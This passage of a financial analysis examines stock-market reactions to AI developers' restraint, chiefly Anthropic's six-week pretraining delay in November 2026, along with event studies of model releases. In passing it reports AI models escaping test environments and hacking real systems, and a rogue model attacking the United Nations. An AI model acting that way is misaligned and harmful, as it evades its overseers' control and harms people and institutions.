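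SoftBank's loss is the hardest to interpret because the share price reflects two pieces of news. Altman had backed the slowdown, but he had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, which meant SoftBank would have to wait longer to turn its stake into cash. Altman linked the two, saying that events in AI safety made it an "ill-advised moment" to list.

Of the three companies behind the calls, only SpaceX had listed shares. Its shares trailed the S&P 500 by about 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from noise. Their price also depends on rockets and satellites, which earn SpaceX much of its money.

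### The next two weeks

The Nasdaq Composite jumped 599 points to a new high one week later, on September 21. Venema (2026), in *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*, attributed large gains at Intel, AMD and Arm to optimism about Meta's new agent. Holloway (2026), in *The Weekly Close*, reported that the index rose 2.36% over that whole week, and that chip shares surged while software shares fell. Gen Digital, which sells antivirus software, was among the biggest losers. Investors had largely reversed the trades they made on September 14.

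Shares fell again on September 28. Dittman (2026), in *Stocks Fall on Fog of War and Fear of AI*, blamed the fall on the war between the United States and Iran and on a rogue OpenAI model that had attacked the United Nations. By October 12 the Nasdaq was 4% above its close on the day of the sell-off.

Investors probably concluded that no slowdown was coming. On the day of the sell-off, Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson had argued that developers were not really slowing down until they announced a halt to training. President Trump had also rejected the idea, calling the fears a hoax. Amodei's plan needed government help because some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems, so Trump's opposition mattered. If the shares recovered quickly because investors stopped believing in a slowdown, the recovery does not show how suppliers' shares would behave during a real one.

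### All developers or only one

An industry-wide slowdown reduces a supplier's sales much more than a delay at one developer. Suppose a chipmaker sells equally to ten developers. Its sales fall by 30% if all ten cut their orders by 30%, but by only 3% if one does. The loss is smaller still if that developer's customers move to its rivals, which then need more chips to serve them. The effect of one developer's delay on the chipmaker's shares would usually be too small for an event study to detect.

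The developer faces the opposite situation, because it may lose customers permanently if it slows down alone, but keeps its place relative to its rivals and spends less if everyone slows down. A large fall in Nvidia's shares therefore doesn't measure what a developer would lose by slowing down alone. Amodei made a related point when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

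Analysts disagreed over which of these situations investors had in mind on September 14. Luria expected a real slowdown to hurt suppliers far more than their customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could stop adding data centers, keep earning money from the ones they had, and end up with more cash. He compared this to Amazon building fewer warehouses after the pandemic, which made its cash flow surge. Dan Ives, another technology analyst, thought that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. He pointed out that Chinese companies were not slowing down and that Zhipu (Z.AI) had just raised another $5 billion.

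Both explanations predict that Meta's shares would rise, but they differ on chips. If rivals were going to race ahead, they would keep buying from Nvidia, and its shares should have held steady. The fall in chip shares fits Luria's explanation better. That explanation also fits investors' selling of Meta and Alphabet shares after some of the companies' results, which was partly due to high spending. But Amazon, one of the largest buyers of chips, fell that morning, whereas Luria's argument implies it should have gained.

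If Luria was right, a shared slowdown would save money for developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and move the losses to suppliers. If Ives was right, those two leaders would be giving up sales to whoever kept going. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei made his proposal and was preparing to list. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from a slowdown that binds everyone, but also more to lose if it slows down alone.

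### OpenAI's "code red"

OpenAI's setbacks are the closest thing to a test of what happens when one developer falls behind. In a memo on December 1, 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health, but it was speeding up its main product for fear of losing users rather than showing restraint.

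Investors could not sell OpenAI's shares, and the available substitutes were poor. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI was worth around $135 billion, less than 4% of Microsoft's market value. If OpenAI had lost a fifth of its value, that would have justified a fall of only about 0.7% in Microsoft's shares. SoftBank was a better substitute because its stake in OpenAI made up much more of its value. Oracle had agreed to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion of computing power, so its shares depended on whether OpenAI could pay.

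On December 2, the first trading day after the news, Nvidia rose 0.9%, Microsoft rose 0.7% and Oracle was almost flat, while the S&P 500 gained 0.2%. These moves don't suggest that investors were alarmed.

Investors may have reacted a week earlier, when SoftBank's shares fell about 10% on November 25 after Gemini 3 impressed users, so they already knew why Altman was worried. A developer that feels threatened may also buy more computing power, which is good for suppliers.

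Nvidia's shares also fell that same day, after the report that Meta might buy Google's chips, which suggests that it can matter to a supplier which developer wins. Google trains and runs its models largely on chips it designs itself, so if customers move from ChatGPT to Gemini, Nvidia can lose sales even when the industry's total spending stays the same.

### The revenue shortfall of December 2026

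On December 4, 2026, Nvidia's shares fell sharply on news that OpenAI, which was still unlisted, was behind its revenue targets. A shortfall at OpenAI could worry chip investors more than its current purchases would suggest, because it had promised to buy far more than its revenue could pay for. In November 2025, Altman said its commitments were about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If revenue grows more slowly than planned, OpenAI has to raise more money from investors or buy less.

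Chip shares had already fallen on similar worries. On October 12 Hock Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Broadcom, warned that a lack of capital could hold back AI construction more than shortages of chips, memory or electricity. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, fell about 2.6% that day, its fourth loss in a row, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide* (2026). Micron lost almost 4%, nearly as much as on September 14, although this time nobody had proposed slowing down for safety.

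Nvidia's fall on December 4 cannot confidently be attributed to OpenAI, because a separate report that day concerned a delayed filing by Nvidia itself. A late filing can signal accounting trouble, which would lower a company's share price however well its customers were doing. Investors were already weighing turmoil in Nvidia's leadership on November 30, when its shares gained only 0.2% while the chip index rose 3.6%, according to Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026). A US jobs report was also due on December 4, days before a meeting at which traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

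Even without the filing, the fall would be weak evidence about restraint, because OpenAI had not chosen to miss its targets. Nvidia's shares also could not show whether OpenAI's missing revenue had gone to a competitor or whether customers were spending less on AI than hoped. Only lower spending would be bad news for the whole industry. Shares in Anthropic, which had listed in November, are a more direct test, since a competitor that was winning OpenAI's customers should gain from the same report.

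## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its listing, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next model, and its shares rose 15.86%. This is the most direct case because Anthropic earns its money from AI models, was at or near the front of AI development, and chose to wait without being forced to by an incident. But its shares had traded on only six earlier days, and other important news about the company came out at about the same time.

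### What Anthropic held back

Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from an enormous amount of data. More training and testing follow before release, so the delay would affect sales only months later. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

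The essay also described several other steps:

- Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse. This pushed back some launches.
- It had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Amodei called this an experiment and might lengthen the wait.
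- It was moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to work on alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months.

Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers could still use all the current Claude models. The delay covered only the pretraining of one model, not the rest of Anthropic's research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

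Some reporters treated these steps as one. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks, but the six weeks apply to pretraining, and the pause in releases has no end date. The shares rose even though an investor who read only such reports would have thought that a nearly finished product was late, which is worse news for sales than a late start to training.

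Outsiders could not check how much Anthropic was giving up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The transfer of more than 100 people, including senior leaders, is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle. Some of the delay had passed before investors heard of it, since pretraining had been due to start in November and the essay appeared on November 30.

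### What investors had read in the prospectus

Shareholders already knew from the September essay that Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. They also had Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public.

Anthropic told investors on the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, that it would not always put profit first. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people affected by its conduct and the responsible development of AI. That could mean, for example, a delay for safety reasons.

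About 90 of the filing's roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic warned that advanced AI developed without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and admitted that its own safeguards were incomplete and that people had already circumvented them. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). These passages describe the dangers of moving too fast or too carelessly, which give shareholders selfish reasons to want some caution.

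Other parts of the prospectus suggested the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI companies, concluded from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would not pace the frontier on its own. It would let outside evaluators in, but any other measures had to apply to the whole industry. He also thought the company played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and Anthropic said it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

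Anthropic had made a similar argument before. In a statement that Stephen Downes quotes in his commentary on Amodei's September essay, the company said a pause by a single laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without achieving much else.

An attentive investor would therefore have expected Anthropic to talk about slowing down but not to do it until others agreed. The delay was probably a surprise, and mildly alarming to anyone who believed the company's own account of how it could lose. If shareholders strongly dislike visible restraint, that should have shown up on November 30.

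Shareholders also had no reason to fear that six weeks without a pretraining run would leave Anthropic short of money. The company had $131 billion on hand before the listing, according to Mowshowitz, and its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, growth he considered slow for the company.

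### From the listing to November 30

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each and began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The shares fell as low as $73.85 the following week, 11% below the offer price.

Anthropic's shares rose 10.98% on Friday, November 27, the day after Thanksgiving, their best day since the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). They closed at $91.88, which implies a Wednesday close of about $82.79, just under the offer price. The S&P 500 gained 1.61% on Friday, and EconoTimes reported no company news to explain Anthropic's larger gain.

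On Monday, November 30, the shares rose another $14.57 to $106.45, their highest close so far. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, put the gain in market value at about $190 billion, to $1.42 trillion. Investors traded 335.5 million shares, 2.3 times as many as in Friday's session, which was shortened for the holiday.

The timing is consistent with a reaction to the essay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) was published at 9:07 a.m. in New York, 23 minutes before regular trading began. The shares then opened about 7% higher, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But the opening price reflected everything investors had learned since the previous close, including over the weekend. The shares gained about another 8% between the opening and the close, when the delay was no longer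 new.

### Other news that weekend and Monday

Rumors spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reported on Monday morning that the company had not confirmed them and that some experts thought the claims were overblown or mistaken. According to 정, Reuters then reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The news was alarming for internet security, but it gave shareholders evidence that Anthropic's models could do extremely difficult research. If the Reuters report came out during trading hours, it could also explain why the shares kept climbing after the opening.

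Bargain hunting is another possible cause. 정 mentions buyers attracted by a price that had been below $83 the week before. The rebound had clearly begun on Friday, before the essay, and the shares gained almost 29% from Wednesday's close to Monday's. Investors who had been waiting for the price to stop falling might have bought on Monday regardless of what Amodei wrote.

AI shares were also rising generally. *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), a German market report, described Monday as the second straight day of gains, led by Alphabet and cybersecurity companies. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% and the S&P 500 0.65%, at the end of what 정 calls their worst November since 2008.

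Alphabet gained 7.4%, mostly for reasons that had little to do with Anthropic's delay. *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026) attributed the rise to Google catching up in AI. The company had released four versions of its Gemini 4 model in about 50 days, and on Sunday Google DeepMind had credited Gemini's leap to AI helping to improve itself, according to Constantin. 金融界's *谷歌-A盘前涨1.74% 连发“王炸”大模型* (2026) reported that Alphabet's shares were already up 1.74% at about 4:17 a.m. in New York, nearly five hours before Lotz's article. The shares were also recovering from a November low of $238.05, according to *Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026).

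Alphabet owns part of Anthropic, so some of its gain could have come from Anthropic's, but this effect was small. A 10% stake would have gained $19 billion on Monday, while Alphabet's market value rose by roughly $250 billion.

The delay may also have contributed to Alphabet's rise by giving Google six more weeks to catch up. But that would be bad news for Anthropic, whose shares rose twice as much as Alphabet's.

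### A comparison without a price history

Six trading days are far too few to estimate Anthropic's alpha and beta. *Anthropic-Aktie trotz KI-Rally im Minus* (2026), published early on November 24, reported that the shares had fallen while other AI shares rallied on Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia. The trading day it covered would, on its own, give Anthropic a negative beta. On Friday, November 27, the shares rose 4.8 times as much as the Nasdaq Composite, which would give a beta of almost 5.

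Luckily, the choice of beta matters little for November 30, because the S&P 500 moved so little. MacKinlay's cruder method, with an alpha of zero and a beta of one, gives:

abnormal return = 15.86% − 0.65% = 15.2%

With a beta of 3, it would still be 13.9%.

A broad index does not capture news that lifted AI companies in particular, so the table compares Anthropic with companies in related businesses. None is a close match. OpenAI was unlisted, and Zhipu and MiniMax had stopped trading for the day in Hong Kong about six hours before Lotz's report. The table uses share price changes from 정 and a market value for Anthropic of $1.23 trillion on Friday evening.

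| Compared with | Its change on Nov. 30 | Anthropic's lead in points | Lead in market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +0.7% | 15.2 | $187 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.5% | 14.4 | $177 billion |
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | +2.7% | 13.1 | $161 billion |
| Average of Alphabet, Micron, Broadcom and Nvidia | +4.8% | 11.0 | $135 billion |
| Alphabet | +7.4% | 8.5 | $104 billion |
| Average of Cloudflare, Palo Alto, Zscaler and CrowdStrike | +9.8% | 6.1 | $75 billion |

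The lead can shrink by more than half depending on the comparison, and each comparison has a problem. Alphabet rose on news about its own models, so subtracting its gain probably removes too much. The cybersecurity companies may not be a clean control for the encryption news, because investors could have bought them in response to the essay. Their shares had also jumped in September, after Amodei warned about AI hacking. The average of the four large AI companies is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't isolate the encryption finding's share of the remaining 11 points.

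Anthropic's lead may not be statistically significant. If its shares have daily noise of 6%, the usual threshold for significance is about 12%, and the lead over the S&P 500 exceeds it but the lead over the four AI companies does not. With noise of 8%, the threshold rises to almost 16%, and neither lead exceeds it. Noise of 8% is plausible for a new listing with few tradable shares. At $83 a share, $81 billion buys about 980 million shares, only 7% of the company.

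The ranking test of Gelbach and colleagues does not help either. Monday's gain was the largest of the six daily changes since the first day's close. But the latest of six changes would be the largest one time in six by chance, so no gain that day, however large, could have passed a 5% test.

The data are more useful for ruling out a large loss. Given the 11-point lead over the four AI companies and an assumed noise of 8%, the range of effects consistent with the data runs from about −5% to +27%, so a loss of more than about $60 billion is unlikely. The encryption news weakens this conclusion because it could have hidden a loss, but to hide a 10% loss completely, everything else would have had to lift the shares by 29% in a day. A loss on the scale of Zhipu's 42% after Kimi K3 can be ruled out fairly confidently.

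### A delay too short to matter

Shareholders may have ignored the delay because it costs them very little. Suppose that all of Anthropic's future profits arrive six weeks late and nothing else changes. If investors require a return of 10% a year, the company is worth less by a factor of:

1.10^(6/52) = 1.011

That is a loss of about 1.1%, or $13 billion, which is too small to detect in a share price that had just moved 11% in a day. The real cost might be even smaller, since Claude's existing versions kept earning money and Anthropic could use the idle computers for other work.

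Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a different reason to think the delay was minor. He works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The group's model predicts that the six-week pretraining delay will set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so much of the progress is not lost.

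Shareholders who worried about restraint had more reason to worry about the 14-day wait than about the six weeks in the headlines. The AI Futures Project expects that applying the wait to every new Anthropic model from now on would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The wait also affects the part of the business that, in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic said it could not do without.

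Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things. A delay can use up much of one company's lead while barely changing when a dangerous capability first appears anywhere. If Anthropic was three months ahead of Google, a six-week delay would use up half its lead.

The loss from a longer pause would therefore rise slowly as long as customers stayed. A six-month delay would cost about 4.7% on the same assumptions, or $57 billion at Friday's price. But customers would start to leave once a rival had a clearly better model, and the loss could then become many times larger. Anthropic would be less exposed than Zhipu was, because before the announcement investors valued Anthropic at around 18 times its annualized revenue, compared with more than 800 times for Zhipu. It would still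 be much more exposed than Apple, which mainly sells phones.

This explanation accounts well for the absence of a fall. It cannot account for a rise of any size.

### A sign that Anthropic was ahead

Investors might have taken the six-week delay as evidence that Anthropic's managers, who know more than outsiders about its next models, were confident of staying ahead, because a company that fears its rivals does not usually give them that much time. The signal is believable because a company about to be overtaken would lose many more customers by waiting than a stronger one would.

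Some evidence supported such confidence. 金融界 described Anthropic as the leader that Google was trying to catch in industry tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated a few weeks earlier that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before, according to ABC News. The reported encryption finding is also consistent with Anthropic being ahead.

But Alphabet also gained, which suggests that investors were impressed by Google as well. A bigger lead for Anthropic should normally have hurt its closest listed rival. Both companies could have gained because investors became more optimistic about AI in general, in which case the signal would explain less of the gains. Investors could also already see Anthropic's lead in published tests, so it is unclear how much they learned about it from the delay.

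A longer pause would strengthen this signal only up to a point. Two months might suggest a comfortable lead, but a year would use up any lead Anthropic could plausibly have. An extension in January could have the opposite effect of the first announcement. Amodei tied an extension to unsatisfactory progress on safety and security, so investors could read it as a sign that Anthropic was struggling to control its models.

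### Less risk of accidents and strict rules

Shareholders might also have thought that more caution made the company a safer investment. Over the summer, according to Johnson, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others had escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. A larger accident could expose Anthropic to lawsuits, lost customers and government orders, and its prospectus had warned that insurance might not cover it. Better protection for the weights also has commercial value, because they are Anthropic's most valuable asset and a thief could copy them.

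Political risk was growing too. Johnson noted that voters' anger about AI had helped define the November midterm elections, and that Democrats planned to make regulation a priority in the new Congress. According to Nolan, more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its listing. A company that slows down voluntarily might face less hostile rules or have more influence over them.

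정 reports that some in the market believed the safety measures had increased trust in Anthropic. Amodei argues that responsible practices attract recruits and sometimes customers. Neither offers evidence that these effects moved the share price.

The size of the gain is a problem for this explanation. If a serious accident would cost Anthropic half its value, an 11% rise would mean that investors lowered their estimate of its probability by around 20 percentage points in a day. A six-week delay, a two-week wait and 100 transferred employees can hardly have caused that. A change of one or two points is more believable, and would be worth roughly $6 billion to $12 billion, about as much as the delay might cost.

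Amodei also asked Congress for rules that would slow all frontier developers. Such rules could suit Anthropic better than waiting alone. Chipmakers' shares had fallen sharply after his first essay, but on November 30 the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index rose 2.74% and Micron rose 6.73%, so investors evidently did not think an industry-wide slowdown had become more likely.

If lower risk did drive the gain, investors should also welcome a longer pause, at least until the lost sales outweighed the added safety. That point might come early, because Anthropic's caution does nothing to stop a rival's model from causing an accident, and any strict rules that followed would apply to Anthropic too.

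### A rise with other causes

The simplest explanation is that the delay had almost no effect and the shares rose for other reasons. They were rebounding from a disappointing first week, AI stocks were up that day, and investors had just heard that Anthropic's models might have found a flaw in advanced encryption. The shares had also gained 11% on Friday, when there was no delay, so a second large gain needs no unusual cause.

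This is the most likely explanation for most of the rise. The delay was also short, which explains why nothing pulled the price down. The essay may have contributed, since the shares jumped soon after it appeared, but its effect can't be separated from that of the weekend's rumors. Headlines that credited the delay with a $190 billion gain are as doubtful as those that blamed Bard's telescope error for a $100 billion loss.

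If other news caused the rise, the price on November 30 is no evidence of how investors would react to a longer pause. They also had good reason to expect a short one. Amodei wrote in the same essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but few investors can have expected that to happen soon. Shareholders who accept a six-week delay from a chief executive who opposes a full stop might react very differently if he changed his mind.

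### December and the decision in January

The four trading days from December 1 to December 4 were too few to show whether the gain would last. With daily noise of 8%, a four-day change would need to exceed about 31% to stand out. Even a 13.7% fall, which would have erased the whole $14.57 gain, would not have been real evidence that Monday's buyers were wrong. News of OpenAI's revenue shortfall on December 4 could also have moved Anthropic's shares in either direction.

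The market's reaction to Anthropic's decision in January should be more informative. By then its shares will have traded for more than a month, still too short to estimate a good market model but long enough to show roughly how much they normally move in a day. An extension would also be easier to interpret if it came on a quiet day, without news of an encryption flaw. A sharp fall would suggest that shareholders had tolerated the first delay only because it was short. Little movement would be weak evidence that shareholders could accept a somewhat longer delay, because Anthropic has already said that an extension is possible and the price may partly reflect that.

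## What studies of many AI announcements find

When a company delays a model and its shares barely move, reporters have little to write about the share price, so the delay doesn't become a famous case like those of Alphabet, Apple and Zhipu. Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing many announcements by a fixed rule before checking how prices moved. Several have done this for AI, but they mostly studied launches rather than delays, and companies that might use AI rather than those that develop it.

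### Why famous cases overstate the loss

Suppose that 100 companies announce delays, that each delay lowers the company's value by 1%, and that share prices also move randomly with a daily standard deviation of 3%. Newspapers mention the share price only if it falls by more than 5%. About nine companies will make the news, with an average fall of 6.4%. Someone who reads only about those nine will think a delay costs over six times as much as it does, and won't hear about the 37 or so companies whose shares rose.

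Mirova's *A trillion dollars race, how ChatGPT affects stock prices* summarizes work by Marcin Pietrzak, who searched reports that US companies filed with regulators between January and May 2023. He found 59 that contained the word "ChatGPT". For 23 of them, the company's stock had a statistically significant abnormal return on the day of the filing or the next day. Chance alone would produce about six if he used the usual 5% test, so investors did react to some of the filings. The other 36 drew no detectable reaction, even at the height of the excitement about ChatGPT. Companies also publish quarterly results in these filings, so ChatGPT may not have caused all 23 reactions.

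### OpenAI's news and the largest technology companies

*Do OpenAI's Activities Affect Big Tech?* (Terada, 2025) measured how shares in Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft moved in short windows around OpenAI's product launches, investments and partnerships. The release of ChatGPT had no statistically significant effect on any of the five stocks.

That is the closest these studies come to testing what happens to a company when a rival publicly pulls ahead. The result is consistent with Alphabet's closing prices in the days after the release, but a short window cannot capture the full market reaction to a threat that took weeks to become obvious.

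Microsoft's investments in OpenAI, one of $1 billion and a later one of several billion, drew neutral reactions. Terada suggests that investors thought the expected benefits balanced the cost. But the sums may have been too small to affect the share price. The first was about 0.1% of Microsoft's market value at the time, so the shares would hardly have moved even if investors had considered the money wasted.

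Two partnerships produced significant gains. Microsoft's shares rose when it built OpenAI's technology into Bing and Edge, and Apple's rose when it added ChatGPT to the iPhone's software. But Apple also promised the new Siri that day, so its gain can't be attributed to ChatGPT alone.

Terada concludes that OpenAI mostly strengthened the large companies' existing businesses instead of competing with them, but the choice of events favors that conclusion. A study of OpenAI's announcements would leave out the fall in Alphabet's shares after Eddy Cue's testimony about Safari, because the report that people were searching less on Google did not come from OpenAI. Picking events by a rule removes the bias toward large falls, but it can also exclude the kind of news that lowers share prices most.

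### Sixty-five model releases

In a larger study, *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) examined how AI releases affected the whole US stock market. They collected 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which they call frontier providers, and 36 by other developers. They then compared shares in companies with high and low exposure to AI.

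They infer a company's exposure from its share price rather than from its products. Their data come from OpenRouter, the marketplace for AI models, and cover 380 trillion tokens that customers used between January 2024 and April 2026. OpenRouter now handles about 2% of the world's use of language models. For each week, they calculate how fast three things grew: tokens used, dollars spent and the number of active users. They combine the three growth rates into one index, the AI factor, weighted so that it captures as much of their shared movement as possible. Then they fit this equation to each company's last 13 weekly returns:

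R = α + β(AI) × AI factor + β(market) × Rm + ε

The study adds one term to the market model and measures returns above the interest rate on safe short-term debt. A company with a high β(AI) tends to gain more than the market explains in weeks when AI use grows unusually fast. Each week, the study sorts about 3,400 companies into five equal groups by β(AI) and subtracts the return of the lowest group from that of the highest.

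The table shows this gap, in percentage points, around the releases. The numbers in parentheses are t-statistics, each estimate divided by its standard error. A value above about 2 is usually considered statistically significant. The adjusted columns exclude the part of the gap explained by six common patterns in share returns, including the market's movement and the tendency of recent winners to keep rising.

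| Window | Frontier releases | Frontier, adjusted | Other releases | Other, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before to day after | 1.13 (2.59) | 0.61 (1.62) | 0.46 (1.49) | 0.28 (1.19) |
| Release day and next day | 0.70 (1.95) | 0.45 (1.53) | 0.38 (1.58) | 0.15 (0.86) |
| Release day to five days after | 1.73 (3.31) | 0.93 (1.80) | 0.98 (2.60) | 0.25 (0.72) |

Exposed companies did better around releases in every window, but none of the adjusted gaps is significant at the 5% level. They also did better in weeks without a frontier release, by an average of 0.34 points, so roughly 0.4 points of the 1.73-point gap would probably have appeared anyway.

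Borri and colleagues describe the response to the other 36 releases as more muted. Their estimates fit that description, but the evidence is weak. In the longest window, the adjusted gaps differ by 0.68 points. If the two sets of releases are independent, the t-statistic for that difference is only about 1.1, so chance could easily explain it.

Choosing the date of an event also takes judgment. The study's calendar lists DeepSeek's R1 twice, on its release date of January 20, 2025 and on January 27, when Nvidia fell 17%. The study used the first date, which was sensible because picking the second would have meant choosing an event by its price reaction. The six-day window includes January 27, but the two shorter windows end before it. Other windows include large market moves unrelated to AI. The Llama 4 window includes April 9, 2025, when President Trump suspended most of his tariffs and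 share prices soared.

The 29 frontier releases also provide less evidence than 29 separate events would. OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash the next day. The study counts them separately, although their event windows cover almost the same days.

### Bond yields and overlapping windows

Overlap is a much bigger problem in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026), which tests whether model releases move interest rates on US government bonds. In theory, investors who expect AI to bring either enormous wealth or human extinction have less reason to save, which should push long-term rates up. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had instead found that yields fell by a total of about 1.5 percentage points around releases in 2023 and 2024, but almost all the models they studied were closed.

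Björkegren extended the sample to 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. His windows run from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. Together they contain 1,457 days, but the period has only about 700 trading days, so the average day falls inside two windows. A simple average would therefore count the same change in yields both after one release and before another.

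He separates them with a regression that explains each day's change in yields by all the releases nearby:

change in yield = μ + sum of α(s) over nearby releases + ε

Here μ is the average daily trend, s is the number of trading days since a release (negative before it), and α(s) is the typical effect on that day. Suppose a Monday comes three trading days after one release and ten before another. The regression treats that day's change as μ + α(3) + α(−10), plus noise. Since α(3) also applies three days after all the other releases, data from those days help separate the two releases' effects on Monday. The total effect is the sum of α(−15) through α(15). Björkegren estimates separate α values for open and closed models. The method assumes that the effects of overlapping releases add up, which might not be true if a second release makes the first look less impressive.

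By 15 days after a closed release, yields on 30-year bonds had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points relative to trend. After an open release, they had risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points. The fall and the difference between the two are statistically significant, while the rise is borderline. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. The contrast between open and closed releases still stood out against 5,000 repeats of the calculation with randomly chosen dates.

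Nobody knows why open and closed models would have opposite effects. Björkegren suggests that open models might encourage more companies to borrow and invest, or that the release dates might coincide with other news. If releases do move interest rates, they also move share prices across the market, and an event study that subtracts the market's return misses that part of the reaction.

Björkegren also looked at shares in large technology companies, but the results were too noisy to support a conclusion. He divided the releases by their LMArena scores, or by how far each model was from the best one available at the time, and found no meaningful difference in how bond yields reacted. So bond investors did not seem to care much whether a new model took the lead, though shareholders of the company that made it might care a great deal more.

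### Gains that turned into losses

ChatGPT's release had little effect on the shares of the five largest technology companies, but it seems to have moved other companies' shares. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023) measured how much of each company's work a language model could speed up. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify 19,265 job tasks by whether access to ChatGPT or similar tools would cut the time needed by at least half. They then used public employee profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, to work out which jobs each company's staff did.

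In the two weeks after ChatGPT came out, shares in the fifth of companies most exposed to AI outperformed those in the least exposed fifth by about 0.4% a day, or roughly 4% in total. The gap was about as large between companies in the same industry. By the end of March 2023 it had grown to more than 9%. However, finance companies fell on average, and in real estate the more exposed companies did worse than the others.

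The sample covers many companies but only one event, so other news from those two weeks could have produced the gap. The head of the Federal Reserve hinted at slower interest rate rises on the day ChatGPT came out. The exposed companies tended to have few physical assets and high valuations, and investors often buy such shares when they expect lower rates. Eisfeldt and colleagues adjusted for the market's movement, but that does not fully remove differences in how shares respond to expected rates.

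Investors later became less optimistic about some of the companies that AI could affect. Prometeia, a financial research firm, studied S&P 500 companies from five days before to ten days after important news about generative AI. In 2026 it added 13 events from May 2025 to February 2026. According to FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*, software and IT stocks beat expectations by an average of 0.37% in the original sample but fell short by 0.75% in the updated figures. Financial companies went from a gain of 0.32% to a loss of 0.33%.

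Prometeia attributed the change in software to how quickly models were improving, which made it easier to imagine customers replacing their software subscriptions with AI. The gains in software shares after Amodei's September essay fit this explanation.

With only 13 new events, a few bad weeks for software shares could explain much of the reversal. But even a modest change in investors' mood makes an average from 2023 a less reliable guide to a decision in 2027, because the same kind of AI news can raise a company's shares in one year and lower them in another.

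### Exposure, adoption and rank

These studies can seem to say more about falling behind than they do, because three different things go by similar names:

- Exposure is how much a company's value depends on AI getting better or spreading, whether or not the company has done anything about it.
- Adoption is whether the company uses AI in its own work.
- Rank is how good a developer's models are compared with those of its rivals.

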